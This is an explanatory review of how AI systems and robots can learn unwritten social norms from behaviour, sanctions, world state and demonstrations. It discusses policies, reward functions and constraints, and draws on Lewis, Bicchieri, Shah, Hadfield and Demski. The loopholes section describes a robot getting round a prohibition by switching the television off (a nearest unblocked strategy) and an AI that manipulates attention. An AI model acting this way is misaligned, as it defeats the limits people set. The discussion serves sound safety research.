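# Learning unwritten human rules from behaviour: methods, uses and risks in human-AI work

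## What unwritten rules are and why they must be learned from behaviour

An unwritten rule is a standard of conduct that the members of a group follow and hold one another to, although no document states it. Families, hospital wards and restaurant kitchens all have such rules. A person or machine that enters a group without knowing its rules has to work them out largely from what people do and how they react.

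*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new care home worker who has to find out, on the first day, where to walk in the common room without disturbing the residents, when and how anyone may change the television channel, and how residents line up when the snacks come out. Nobody provides a list of these rules, so the worker learns them from what others do and from their corrections, disapproving looks and occasional reprimands. Colleagues expect this to happen reasonably fast. A care robot in the same room would face the same task, which current systems do not yet do reliably. In a simulated community with a hidden rule, the strongest language model tested finished its errand without a violation in 55.3% of trials.

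### Norms, conventions and other regularities

Unwritten rules are usually called norms. In *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, Kelly, Westra and Setman (2025) define norms as the social rules that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for members of a community in different situations. They add that norms can influence behaviour without an explicit code, though laws state some of them, such as which side of the road to drive on.

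Several other things look like norms from the outside. A coffee counter has all of them.

| Term | Meaning | At the coffee counter |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | Anything people in a group do often, whether or not a norm requires it | Most customers come before nine |
| Preference | What a person would choose for his or her own reasons, whatever others do | Many customers take milk |
| Convention | One of several workable ways of coordinating, which people follow because others follow it | The line forms to the left of the till, though the right would do as well |
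| Norm | A shared standard that sorts behaviour in a group into acceptable and unacceptable, and that members keep up by their expectations and reactions | Customers wait their turn |
| Sanction | A reaction that marks behaviour as unacceptable, from a frown or silence to exclusion or a fine | The people behind glare at someone who pushes in |

The examples of milk and waiting come from *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019). Many customers take milk in their coffee, but nobody insists that the next customer do so, whereas customers do expect one another to get in line. A camera over the counter would record arriving early, taking milk, lining up on the left and waiting in the same way, as things that customers usually do. The categories also overlap. A customer who starts a second line on the right may well get a glare, and the convention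 of lining up on the left has then become a norm too.

Researchers disagree about whether sanctions belong in the definition of a norm. Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a certain context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and demand that others do too. This demand often leads to sanctions, but a community could follow a norm so well that nobody has ever had to punish a breach. Li and colleagues include observable sanctions in their definition. The choice matters in practice because a learner that relies on sanctions to detect norms will miss any norm that people reliably obey. Malle and colleagues point out that people express disapproval less often in societies with high compliance, which are the societies where one would want such a learner to learn.

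### Lewis on conventions, Bicchieri on social norms

The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account of convention in his book *Convention* (1969). He began with coordination problems, in which each person wants to match what the others do and more than one way of matching would work. Drivers, for example, are equally safe whether they all keep left or all keep right. For Lewis, a regularity in how people act in such a recurring situation is a convention when everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that each person knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

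According to Rescorla (2024) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main philosophical task is to explain what conventions are and how they differ from mere regularities. Eating, sleeping and breathing, for example, are things everybody does, but they are not conventions. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view, but disputes its requirement of a group. The note argues that a single person can have conventions, which are arbitrary patterns that coordinate that person's past and future selves. If so, a stable and arbitrary pattern in one colleague's work may be a convention in the full sense without binding anyone else.

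People mostly follow conventions without being made to. Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who works on game theory and experiments, explains in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014) that once a group has settled on a convention, anyone who departs from it is immediately worse off, as a driver on the wrong side of the road would be. Following a social norm, by contrast, often goes against a person's immediate interest, as when waiting in line takes time. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Bicchieri calls a behavioural rule a social norm in a population if enough members know that the rule exists and applies to a given type of situation, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. The first is that they believe enough others follow the rule, which she calls an empirical expectation. The second, a normative expectation,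 is that they believe enough others expect them to follow it, and may be ready to punish them if they don't.

She illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Someone who cares only about these sums will defect whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. A person who follows a norm of cooperation and holds both expectations ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, defecting on a cooperator third and being the only cooperator last. This person's best choice is therefore to do whatever the other does. The norm has turned a conflict of interest into a coordination problem, but only for people who hold the expectations, and they may go back to defecting once they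 see others defect.

On Bicchieri's account, a habit is also not a social norm if people would keep it up after everybody else stopped. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, and people in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter, but neither habit is a social norm because people have their own reasons for it. She distinguishes moral norms from social norms on similar grounds, since people think a moral norm binds them whatever others do. For example, "nobody else pays either" is a passable excuse for not paying one's dues, but what others do would not excuse an atrocity.

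### What people do and what people approve of

Bicchieri's two expectations correspond to what Malle and colleagues call prevalence (how common a behaviour is in a group) and normative demand (how strongly members demand it of each other). The two usually rise and fall together because people tend to obey strong demands. But demand sometimes persists after compliance has begun to fall, and a behaviour may be very common under weak demand if it benefits the people who do it. Demand also varies in degree, from what people frown upon to what they forbid, while counting how often a behaviour occurs measures only its prevalence.

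*The Rules We Live By* describes a case in which there is a wide gap between what people commonly do and what they approve of. In some countries, the law forbids bribing officials and many citizens privately condemn it, yet bribery is widespread and people tolerate it. A machine that assumed people approve of whatever is common would learn to pay bribes there.

Members of a group can also be wrong about what the others think. Every landlord interviewed in Oregon in a study in the early 1970s was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when people privately reject a standard but follow it in public, and each takes the others' compliance as a sign that they believe in it. Norms that most people dislike can survive this way, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's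 *Social Norms* entry, many existing norms are inefficient or even widely unpopular. Bicchieri reports that people's beliefs about what the relevant group thinks predict their behaviour more reliably than their own moral opinions, which often fail to predict it. A survey of private opinions could therefore miss the norm people are following.

### Why nobody writes them down

One reason people must learn unwritten rules from behaviour is that there are so many of them. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes, such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named belonged to only one scene. This was early research, reported in a sentence, so the exact figure is not strong evidence. But if the true figure is close to that, a written code for a single building would need a new list for almost every room, and people seldom write even a short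 one. Signs that state a norm are rare, and spoken instructions may be even rarer.

Formal documents also leave much out. Social norms are much vaguer than laws about whom they bind, when they apply and what follows from a breach. Bicchieri gives the example of employment, where a contract regulates the relationship between employer and employee, but concerns about reputation and the threat of gossip or blacklisting usually influence conduct more. Norms also change, sometimes fast, as those on smoking did, so any list of them would need constant revision.

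The most stubborn obstacle is that people do not notice the rules they follow. According to *The Rules We Live By*, people often follow norms automatically. They use cues to match a situation to similar past ones, then do what is normal there without deliberating. They become aware of the beliefs behind their behaviour only when something contradicts those beliefs. A colleague asked to write down the rules of the common room would probably leave out the ones everybody follows.

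Sociologists have exposed such rules through breaching experiments, in which a researcher deliberately breaks a rule that everyone takes for granted and records what happens. Harold Garfinkel, who made the method known in the 1960s, asked students to act like lodgers in their parents' homes. The students were polite and distant, and their families reacted with bewilderment and anger. Some accused the students of being selfish or mean. Garfinkel regarded these exercises as demonstrations and thought "experiment" was too grand a word for them.

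In the 1970s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had his students board crowded New York subway trains and ask seated passengers for their seats. When the students gave no reason, 56% of passengers got up. When they gave a trivial one, that it was hard to read a book standing, the share fell to 37%. Milgram's team thought that passengers who heard no reason assumed a good one, such as illness, and that the trivial reason prevented this. The students found the task very hard. Several could not get the words out, and some who did get a seat felt a need to act ill.

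In a second study, from 1986, Milgram and colleagues had people cut into 129 waiting lines at ticket counters, betting parlours and similar places in New York. When one intruder cut in, somebody objected in 54% of cases. When two did, somebody objected in 91%. When there was one intruder and two confederates stood passively between the intruder and the people behind, somebody objected in only 5%. The rule was presumably the same in every line, but a newcomer who had watched only the lines with these buffers would have seen almost no objections and might have concluded that pushing in was acceptable.

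### Why general knowledge is not enough

A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, starts with a good deal of knowledge about manners, and many tests of social understanding draw on it. Li and colleagues mention Social Chemistry, in which a model reasons about rules of thumb that people wrote for everyday situations, and Social IQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about familiar social encounters. A model may do well on both because its training text covered the same kinds of situations.

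A robot cannot use such knowledge to work out what the television in a particular care home's common room shows on a Sunday afternoon, because two homes may have opposite rules. If it guesses from the most common practice, it will be right in most homes and wrong in the others, with no way to tell from the guess which kind of home it is in. Li and colleagues made their 50 hidden norms arbitrary so that recall could not be mistaken for learning. They modelled them on "silly rules", which people enforce although breaking them harms nobody directly. Some of the norms put a marked zone of the floor off limits, and others require the line at a service counter to bend into a zigzag or a staircase.

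General knowledge is still a useful starting point. Malle and colleagues argued that designers should give a machine the legal, moral and social norms that suit its role, and that the machine should then revise them through instruction, observation and people's approval or disapproval. Large language models, which were not yet in wide use at the time, now come with much of this initial knowledge, but they still have to learn local norms from observation.

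### A vocabulary for decisions

Researchers who build such learners describe behaviour as a series of decisions, whether the one deciding is a resident in a snack queue or a robot. A state is the parts of the current situation that matter to the choice, such as who is standing where and who is next. An action is what the agent does in that state. In the simulated communities of Li and colleagues, an agent can step in one of four directions or wait. A demonstration is a record of successive states and the actions a person took in them, such as a video of one resident going from the door to the snack trolley. A policy is a rule or model that gives the probability of each action in each state. If a resident who finds three people waiting joins the end of the line 98 times in 100 and otherwise goes straight to the trolley, the resident has a policy for that state, whether or not they could describe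 it.

A reward function is a numerical score of outcomes that stands for what an agent is trying to achieve. A constraint is a limit on permitted actions or states that holds whatever the goal. One can express a norm in either form, and the two have different consequences. Li and colleagues give their newcomer the reward

R = R_task − λω

where R_task is the score for its own errand, ω is 1 if its last move broke the norm and 0 if it did not, and λ is the size of the penalty. The forbidden move remains physically possible; the agent simply pays for it. Suppose that pushing in saves time worth 3 points and that λ is 2. An agent that maximises R will push in and come out a point ahead, whereas an agent under a constraint would wait however much time it lost. Li and colleagues in fact use both ideas, since their main measure of success counts a trial only if the newcomer completes its errand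 with no violation at all.

A machine can use a learned model of a group's norms to behave as the people around it do, or to compare people's own decisions with the model and flag those that look wrong.

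## Deciding what to learn: actions, goals or rules

Suppose a care home wants a robot to carry trays from the kitchen to the common room, and has recordings of staff making the trip. The short route takes 20 seconds and passes between the television and the residents. The long route, behind the armchairs, takes 30 seconds. When the television is on, staff take the long route on 97% of trips. From these recordings the robot could learn what staff do, what they are trying to achieve, or what they must not do.

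### A policy, a reward function or a set of constraints

The simplest option is a policy, P(a | s), where a is the action and s the situation. If there are only a few situations, a learner can get it by counting:

P(a | s) = (times staff took action a in situation s) / (times staff were in situation s)

Here P(long way | television on) is 0.97. When there are too many situations to estimate the probabilities by counting, a neural network can estimate them instead. Training adjusts the network until it gives the recorded actions a high probability. Researchers call this behavioural cloning when the trained model acts on its predictions. A policy contains no information about why staff avoid the short way.

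Inverse reinforcement learning tries to supply the reason. It assumes that people choose the action with the best expected outcome, and looks for a reward function R that would make the recorded actions the best ones:

a* = argmax over a of E[R | s, a]

In this formula, a* is the action the person chooses, and E[R | s, a] is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s. In practice, learners usually assume noisily rational choice, meaning that people choose better options more often but not always, which would account for the other three trips in 100. For the trays, a learner might consider reward functions of this form:

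R = −(seconds taken) − p × (1 if the carrier crosses in front of the television while it is on, otherwise 0)

Staff generally prefer losing 30 to losing 20 + p, so p must be more than 10. But the learner cannot put an upper limit on p unless it knows how often staff make mistakes.

The remaining option is to take the goal as known, in this case a quick delivery, and to learn only the limits on how one may pursue it. If C is the set of forbidden combinations of situation and action, the robot should

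maximise E[R_task] subject to (s, a) ∉ C at every step

where R_task is again the score for the errand alone. The learner's job is to find C from the options that people pass up. In the care home, C would contain crossing in front of the television while it is on.

The three models may agree about every recorded trip and still disagree about a new one. Suppose a cleaning cart will block the long way for another minute, and no recording contains anything like this. The policy learned by counting has no entry for the situation. A neural network will still produce an answer, based on the recorded situations it treats as similar, and that answer may well be to take the long way even though it is blocked.

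The robot with a reward function compares a total of 20 + p for crossing with 60 + 30 = 90 for waiting and then going round. It crosses if p is below 70 and waits if p is above 70. The recordings of staff fit a p of 15 as well as a p of 500, so they don't determine which it will do. The robot with a constraint waits for as long as the cart stays there. A member of staff might cross quickly and apologise, which none of the three models would predict.

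If the robot's errand changes to fetching a resident's glasses, the tray policy is of little use. The reward function is partly useful because the penalties for taking time and for crossing probably still apply. The constraint still applies in full because it doesn't depend on the errand, which is the main practical advantage of learning rules. But a constraint gives the least guidance of the three. It only rules out some routes, and the robot needs a goal from another source to choose among the rest.

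The Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality* describes an early study by Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues that compared learning a reward function with learning a policy, using a robot car that drove alongside a human. One version of the robot inferred the human driver's reward function and predicted the driver's actions from it, while another predicted the actions directly with a neural network. The version with the reward function needed less data and coped better in situations unlike those in training. With enough data, direct prediction did better, and it did far better when the driver's behaviour strongly violated the assumptions behind the inferred reward. Both versions had an exact model of everything in the environment except the human, so the comparison is weak evidence about settings where the robot must learn that too.

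### The case for learning what not to do

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. One approach is to have a system learn human values and then pursue them, but a very capable system that has learned slightly wrong values could do great damage. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more modest target in *Following human norms*, a January 2019 post in the online series *Value Learning*.

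Shah argued that people don't need a system that does exactly what they want, as long as they can keep learning and building better ones. It would be enough if no system made a mistake so bad that it ended this process. He therefore divided the problem into learning what to do and learning what not to do. He expected ordinary AI research to make progress on what to do anyway. Catastrophes happen when a system doesn't know what not to do, so he thought safety researchers should work on that.

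Children learn not to litter, not to take other people's things, and what not to say in public, and Shah took this as evidence that a machine could learn such norms too. Values are hard to define, and people don't fully know their own, whereas most people learn their society's norms fairly well. Researchers also know many norms already, so they can check whether a system follows them. Shah thought norms were easier to learn than values in full, but he did not say that learning them was easier than other approaches to safety, such as building systems that accept correction.

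He also suggested that a machine might find evidence in the state of its surroundings. If a carpet is clean, people have presumably kept muddy shoes off it, and if a vase is intact, they have presumably taken care not to knock it over. Another source of methods is research on ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent joins a team without prior coordination. Most of that work was about tasks such as playing football, but Shah expected that in more realistic settings the agent would also have to infer the team's norms.

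Children show that norms can be learned, but the trials of Li and colleagues showed that language models still learn them unreliably. The part of the argument about priorities is stronger. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* supports it in a different way, arguing that the motivations that matter most for safety are those that lead an AI system to reject options for going rogue. These motivations apply to actions rather than long-term outcomes, and a project that relies on them can tolerate more error than one that needs the system's long-term goals to be exactly right.

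One reader of Shah's post replied that it combined three ideas that could in principle be separated. The first is that norms mostly prohibit actions, though some require them, such as helping an injured person. The second is that norms are incomplete, because they restrict behaviour without identifying a single best option, whereas a reward function ranks every option. The third is that norms belong to groups rather than individuals. Shah agreed, but was more hopeful about research that tackled all three together because he thought they interact. The distinction between individuals and groups affects the choice of data, since recordings of one person alone may be enough to learn that person's limits but cannot show what a group demands of its members.

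Shah himself pointed out several weaknesses. Powerful AI would probably change technology quickly, and new technology may need new norms. A system that follows existing norms might be unable to create new ones or adapt to them. Most current methods also train a system to maximise a score, and norm following is not obviously an optimisation problem. The formula with C above makes it one, but only if somebody supplies the goal and C has clear boundaries. Real norms are vague, and few people could say, for example, how long a robot may stand in front of the television before it is in the way.

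### What a contract leaves out

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar difficulty between people. In a principal-agent problem, one person (the principal, such as an employer) relies on another (the agent, such as an employee) to act for them, but the two may want different things. According to *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), the ideal solution would be a complete contingent contract, which specifies what the agent must do in every possible circumstance, but in practice nobody can write one.

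Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a badly specified reward function to an incomplete contract. Designers leave things out of a reward function for much the same reasons employers leave things out of a contract. Between people, the gaps do relatively little harm because norms and laws outside the contract fill them. For example, an agreement with a cleaner doesn't mention vases, but both sides understand that the cleaner shouldn't deliberately smash them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on how to build AI that can replicate the way people connect a contract to these norms and laws.

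They want the machine to be able to read and predict how a community will respond, whatever its norms. They do not want designers to write a particular community's norms into it, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract. They argue that following norms will be necessary for aligning AI with human values, while Shah argues that it may be sufficient to avoid catastrophe. The first claim could easily be true even if the second is false.

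The analogy is limited because a cleaner has decades of experience of other people's homes, and a job and a reputation to lose. A robot has neither the experience nor the incentives unless its designers provide a substitute, so they have to solve two problems that an employer can mostly ignore: how the robot learns what the contract leaves out, and why it should comply.

### Why recordings of behaviour are not enough

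*Learning Normativity*, a research agenda by Abram Demski, argues that designers cannot get norms just by recording enough behaviour. Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, roughly what people have in mind when they say that someone "should" do something. Common behaviour contains a lot of information about what is correct, but the two are not the same.

Demski's main example is language. People make slips when they speak and write, so a child hears both correct usage and mistakes, and has to tell them apart. Native speakers recognise correct usage better than they produce it, and can often repair a sentence that came out wrong. Yet they can't state the rules of their own grammar, which linguists are still trying to work out. Demski contrasts this with GPT language models, which learn to imitate the text people write, including the mistakes. In the care home, a robot that imitated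 staff perfectly would cross the residents' view on three trips in 100, as staff do.

A learner therefore needs evidence besides recordings. Demski lists people's judgements that something was good or bad, rules that hold in typical cases, and instruction on how to act and how to think. He warns that any piece of evidence may be wrong, since teachers make mistakes and dictionaries contain spelling errors, so the learner should not treat even approval as certain to be correct. He also holds that norms result from complicated negotiation between people and need not maximise any set of values. If so, a norm may have no underlying reward function for inverse reinforcement learning to find. Even where one exists, behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from their errors.

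Developers have since added much of this feedback. In the most common method, people compare pairs of answers from a model, and the developer trains the model towards the answers people prefer. In *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI researchers, Gillian Hadfield (2025) objects that this still treats norms as something to extract from individuals. In her view, what people find acceptable depends on processes they share, from courts to a conversation about whether it was all right for a co-worker to leave the milk out. Norms result from these processes and change with them, so a model that has stored a set of norms will go out of date.

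Hadfield wants AI systems to have normative competence, her term for the general ability people already have to perceive and predict the state of a group's norms. Her example of a system that lacks it is an image generator instructed not to draw only white men. When somebody asks for German soldiers of 1943, it follows that instruction and produces pictures that no human would produce. A human designer would have understood the purpose of the picture or asked about it.

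In the notation above, such a system would learn something like P(the group disapproves | action, situation, group). It would predict disapproval, whereas a policy predicts how common an action is, and it would take the group as an input, which a fixed set C does not. Hadfield argues that learners should attend to whom people punish and for what, because punishment keeps the norms in place, whereas many models of norms look only at compliance. Her laboratory was testing whether newcomer agents built on language models detect arbitrary rules better when their prompts direct them to punishment. The talk described this as work in progress, so it illustrates the idea but gives little evidence for it.

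In the abstract for *Alignment is social*, the ICML version of the talk, she also proposes training models to justify their behaviour in debate and having human juries oversee what models do. Both proposals address a gap in learning from observation, since a group may not yet have decided whether something new is acceptable.

### Loopholes and superhuman skill

Suppose the robot is late with the tea and has learned never to cross in front of the television while it is on. It could switch the television off, cross, and switch it on again. None of these steps is in C, but the residents would still be furious. AI safety researchers call this a nearest unblocked strategy. When a prohibition blocks an agent's best plan, the agent finds the closest plan that the prohibition doesn't cover. A more capable agent can find more such plans.

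Shah raised this problem in his post, and a reader asked how pessimistic he was about it. He replied that it was too early to tell. He thought such strategies very likely if the system's norms were never updated, but said things might be fine if the norms evolved as fast as the world changed.

For small harms this is a reasonable answer. The residents would complain the first time, and a robot that learns from complaints would extend the rule to switching the television off. But the correction comes after the harm. Shah's argument was about avoiding mistakes that people cannot recover from, and a single loophole may be enough to cause one. A learner could reduce the risk by keeping several possible readings of each norm, with a probability for each, and avoiding actions that any plausible reading forbids. This would make it slower and more cautious. Taken too far, it would also stop a robot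 from entering a burning flat, because people do not enter private homes uninvited.

Another objection applies even to an agent that doesn't look for loopholes. A reader of Shah's post imagined a society with a strong norm that people may say whatever they like and should try to be interesting. This does little harm among humans because they can only make themselves somewhat more interesting. A far more skilled AI system following the same norm might find a sequence of words that holds people's attention so powerfully that it effectively hacks their brains. Shah agreed that this was a potential problem and grouped it with others that arise when technology changes faster than norms. Another participant said a milder form already existed in media that amplify controversy at the expense of truth.

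This objection is harder to answer, because many norms rely on limits that nobody had to state. Staff in a care home may interrupt a nurse with a question, and the norm sets no maximum because a person has only a few questions an hour, whereas a machine could have hundreds. Nobody has ever asked that many, so no recording would contain a reprimand for it, and a learner that relied on reprimands would conclude that it was allowed. For actions beyond human ability, designers cannot expect to learn the limits from human behaviour and will have to set some themselves.

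### Stating the norms instead

Some norms don't have to be learned from behaviour because somebody has put them into words. The philosopher H. P. Grice described four that people follow in conversation: say enough, say what is true, be relevant and be clear. A listener who assumes speakers are trying to cooperate in this way can often work out what they mean when they say it badly.

Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, wrote these norms into the prompt of an agent built on the language model GPT-4. They added a fifth norm: if an instruction broke one of the others, the agent should infer the meaning or ask. The agent helped a person collect gems in a simple grid game with coloured keys and locked doors. Across 25 grids, it received 55 instructions, of which 20 were clear and the rest were incomplete, ambiguous, irrelevant or impossible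 to carry out. A second version of the agent had a similar prompt without the norms.

The agent with norms got 95.27% of actions right, against 74.73% for the agent without. Its answers were shorter, averaging 228 characters compared with 401. In one case, the person asked for "the red keys" when two red doors stood in front of a gem. The agent with norms worked out that the person needed two keys, while the other brought one. When the agent with norms had to identify what, if anything, was wrong with each of the 55 instructions, it was right for 52. The other three were clear instructions that it classed as incomplete.

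The gain is large, but its cause is less certain. The version with norms also had to name the fault in an instruction and explain its reasoning, which may have helped regardless of the norms it used. The first author scored all the answers. The prompt took a lot of manual work, which Saad and colleagues say would not be sustainable for broader and more dynamic tasks. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might need less help.

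Even if the gain is real, the study concerns general norms that a philosopher had already formulated. It doesn't show that staff could state the rules of their own common room, and often they can't. Hadfield also objects to relying on written principles, such as the constitutions some developers use to train their models. Principles like due process are general so that they can last, and a society needs courts and procedures to decide what they mean in a given case. Demski is more accepting of stated rules, as long as the learner treats them as very likely to apply in typical cases rather than as always true. A designer could follow both by stating the norms people can put into words and having the system keep learning how the group applies them.

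### Which target suits which job

Whether a machine should learn actions, goals or rules depends mostly on how much its work will differ from the recordings and on whether anyone can tell it the goal.

| Job | What to learn | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what a colleague will do next in familiar situations | A policy | With plenty of data it needs no assumption about why people act as they do |
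| Taking over a task in a setting that will change | A reward function | It can rank options that nobody has recorded, if the assumptions about people's choices hold |
| Running various known errands among people | Constraints | The same limits apply to every errand |
| Warning people about decisions that break a rule | Constraints | A policy would also pick out choices that are merely unusual |
| Moving between groups with different rules | What each group disapproves of | Rules learned in one group may be wrong in the next |
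| Following general norms that people can put into words | Little at first; state the norms | Learning can then concentrate on local rules and unclear cases |

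## Collecting behaviour that carries evidence of a rule

Suppose the care home wants its robot to learn the common room's rules before it carries a tray there. The robot can watch what residents and staff do, notice what they object to, inspect the state of the room, ask someone for a demonstration, or ask what the rules are. In the table below, a candidate rule is a possible norm that the robot weighs against the evidence.

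| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Which acts are probably allowed, and so which candidate rules are wrong | Whether people avoid other acts because of a norm, a habit or a preference |
| Violation | How often people break a rule, and when | That it is a violation, unless somebody reacts or the robot already knows the rule |
| Sanction | That somebody disapproves of what just happened | Which part of it was wrong, or anything about norms that nobody breaks |
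| State of the surroundings | What people took care to keep or produce before the robot arrived | Who did so, and whether others demand it |
| Demonstration given to teach | What the teacher wants the learner to notice | How people do the task when nobody is learning from them |
| Stated rule | The reason for a rule, and cases that rarely occur | Whether people follow it, and any rule they have never noticed |

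### How much one observation is worth

One way to compare these kinds of evidence is to count the candidate rules that an observation excludes. If n candidates are equally likely and only k fit what the robot has seen, the observation provides log₂(n/k) bits of information, so one bit halves the number of candidates.

If a robot has 50 equally likely candidate rules and sees a resident walk behind the armchairs, which 40 of them allow, it gains log₂(50/40), or about 0.3 bits. A reprimand for something that only 5 of them forbid gives it log₂(50/5), or about 3.3 bits, which is about ten times as much. Ten compliant acts could also cut the 50 candidates to about 5, but only if each act excluded another fifth of those that remained. In practice people repeat themselves, and the hundredth resident to walk behind the armchairs excludes the same ten candidates as the first, so recordings of varied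 situations are more useful than a long recording of one.

These figures assume that nobody breaks the rule unnoticed. In Li and colleagues' simulated community, a public sanction immediately followed every violation, and each learning session included at least one rule-breaker for the newcomer to observe. Real groups don't guarantee either condition. In Milgram's waiting lines, somebody objected to a lone intruder in only 54% of cases. If the robot does something that 10 of the 50 candidates forbid and nobody reacts, it could rule out all ten only if people always objected. If they object 54% of the time, the probability that the act is forbidden falls only from 20% to about 10%. At the 5% rate that Milgram's team found when two passive confederates stood behind the intruder, it falls to 19%.

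The reason for a sanction can also be unclear. A resident who glares at the robot may object to its route, its speed or its squeaking wheel, and the learner gains the 3.3 bits only if it picks the right one. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which treats many kinds of human feedback as choices, cites experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner based on how well it did relative to their expectations. A resident might therefore praise a robot that usually spills the tea for a trip that would get a nurse reprimanded.

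A recording must also include the circumstances that a rule depends on. Of the 50 norms that Li and colleagues wrote, 12 depend only on where a person steps, so a log of positions would be enough to learn them. Another 11 govern how or when a person acts, so the recording may need to include the time or that person's earlier moves. The remaining 27 concern queuing and sharing seats, doors and space. For those, the recording may also need to show where other people are, which seats they have taken or which social group a person belongs to.

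### What people leave behind

A robot can learn from what people did before it arrived by looking at the results. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm for doing this, which is the source of Rohin Shah's remark that an intact vase is evidence of care. In the paper's example, a woman called Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time without breaking the vase, which the algorithm treats as evidence that she wants it intact.

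1. It describes the room by a few features, such as the number of broken vases, whether someone is on a carpet and which door they have reached. A candidate reward function gives each feature a weight, and θ stands for the whole set of weights.
2. For a given θ, it calculates how probable each possible sequence of Alice's moves would have been, assuming noisily rational choice.
3. It adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that end with the room as the robot found it. This gives p(s₀ | θ), where s₀ is the room's present state.
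4. It adjusts θ to make this probability as high as possible, with some allowance for which weights were plausible beforehand.
5. It adds the result to the reward for the errand, θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_errand, where λ sets how much the errand counts. The robot then plans its route with θ_final.

An example with invented numbers shows why step 3 favours a penalty on broken vases. Suppose a person who doesn't care about the vase knocks it over on 20% of crossings, and a careful person on 1%. After one crossing, an intact vase is only 0.99/0.80, or about 1.2, times as likely if Alice is careful. After ten crossings, the probability that the vase is still intact is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, if she is careful and 0.80¹⁰, or 11%, if she is not, so an intact vase is now about eight times as likely if she is careful.

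The robot can learn very little from the carpets in the example, because they would look the same whether or not Alice had walked on them. A missing trace is evidence that someone didn't do something only if doing it would have left a trace. On a pale carpet that shows every footprint, a lack of footprints would suggest that Alice had not walked there.

Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with two simpler safeguards in small grid worlds. One penalised any change in the room's features, and the other penalised making other states harder to reach. All three saved the vase. When a toy train was running round the room, however, the penalty on change made the robot step on the train immediately, since a broken train stays where it is. In another room, the train needed a fresh battery to keep going, and the robot's errand didn't mention it. Both safeguards counted using up a battery as damage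 and let the train stop. The algorithm inferred a positive weight for a running train from the missing battery and the train's motion, so it delivered the battery. In a room with two apples in a basket, it picked more apples although nobody had asked for any. Shah and colleagues were not sure that this was desirable, because a robot might carry out a task it had inferred instead of the one it was given.

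When the vase stood far from Alice's route, the method failed if the algorithm was given her starting point. No sensible path from there would have endangered the vase, so the algorithm gave broken vases a weight near zero and the robot broke the vase. When the algorithm treated every starting point as possible, some paths did pass the vase, and the robot avoided it. The algorithm also needs an estimate of how long Alice has been acting, and it learns little if that estimate is too short. If the estimate is too long, the algorithm still learns what not to break but underestimates how much she wanted the things she did, because picking only two apples in 100 steps would imply that she didn't want apples much. The method also misses anything people value but did not bring about, such as the oxygen in the air.

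All this assumed that the robot knew exactly how the room worked and that researchers had chosen the right features by hand. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced both with learned models and reproduced specific skills of simulated robots from a single state. That makes the idea more practical, but reproducing a skill is different from identifying a norm. In a shared common room, an intact vase may mean that residents demand care from each other or that each of them happens to be careful, and the vase alone doesn't show which.

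### Demonstrations meant to teach

People who know that someone is learning from them act differently. A cook washes her hands after touching raw chicken, but when she is teaching a beginner, she also makes sure that the beginner sees her do it. Ho, Littman and colleagues modelled this difference in *Showing versus Doing* and tested the model on people.

In the model, a person who is just doing a task makes noisily rational choices, and an observer infers the goal from them. A person who is showing the task anticipates the observer's inference and favours routes that make the goal clear:

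P(showing route j | goal R) ∝ P(observer infers R | j)^α

The higher α is, the more strongly the teacher prefers clear routes. Suppose the north and south corridors are equally good routes to the linen cupboard, and carers going there use each half the time. Carers going to the kitchen take the north corridor on 40% of trips and the south on 10%. If both destinations are equally likely beforehand, an observer who sees a carer enter the north corridor can infer a 56% chance that the carer is going to the cupboard, or 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4). For the south corridor, the chance is 83%, or 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1). A carer who is showing the observer the way to the cupboard would take the south corridor on 60% of trips with α = 1, and on 88% with α = 5.

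In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid towards one of three goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, the model predicted that the second group would choose the clearer route more often. They did, on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, against 1.05 for the first group. The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but the second group swerved more often on their way to it, so the model does not capture everything that teachers do.

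The second experiment was closer to learning a rule. Another 58 people crossed a grid in which orange, purple and cyan tiles might each be safe or lose them 2 points, and they knew which colours were safe. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes, while those who were showing it detoured over several safe colours and walked back and forth between them. The showing group revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the other group. When Ho and colleagues ran a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm on both sets of routes, it recovered the tiles' true values better from the showing routes, even though it did not model people as teaching.

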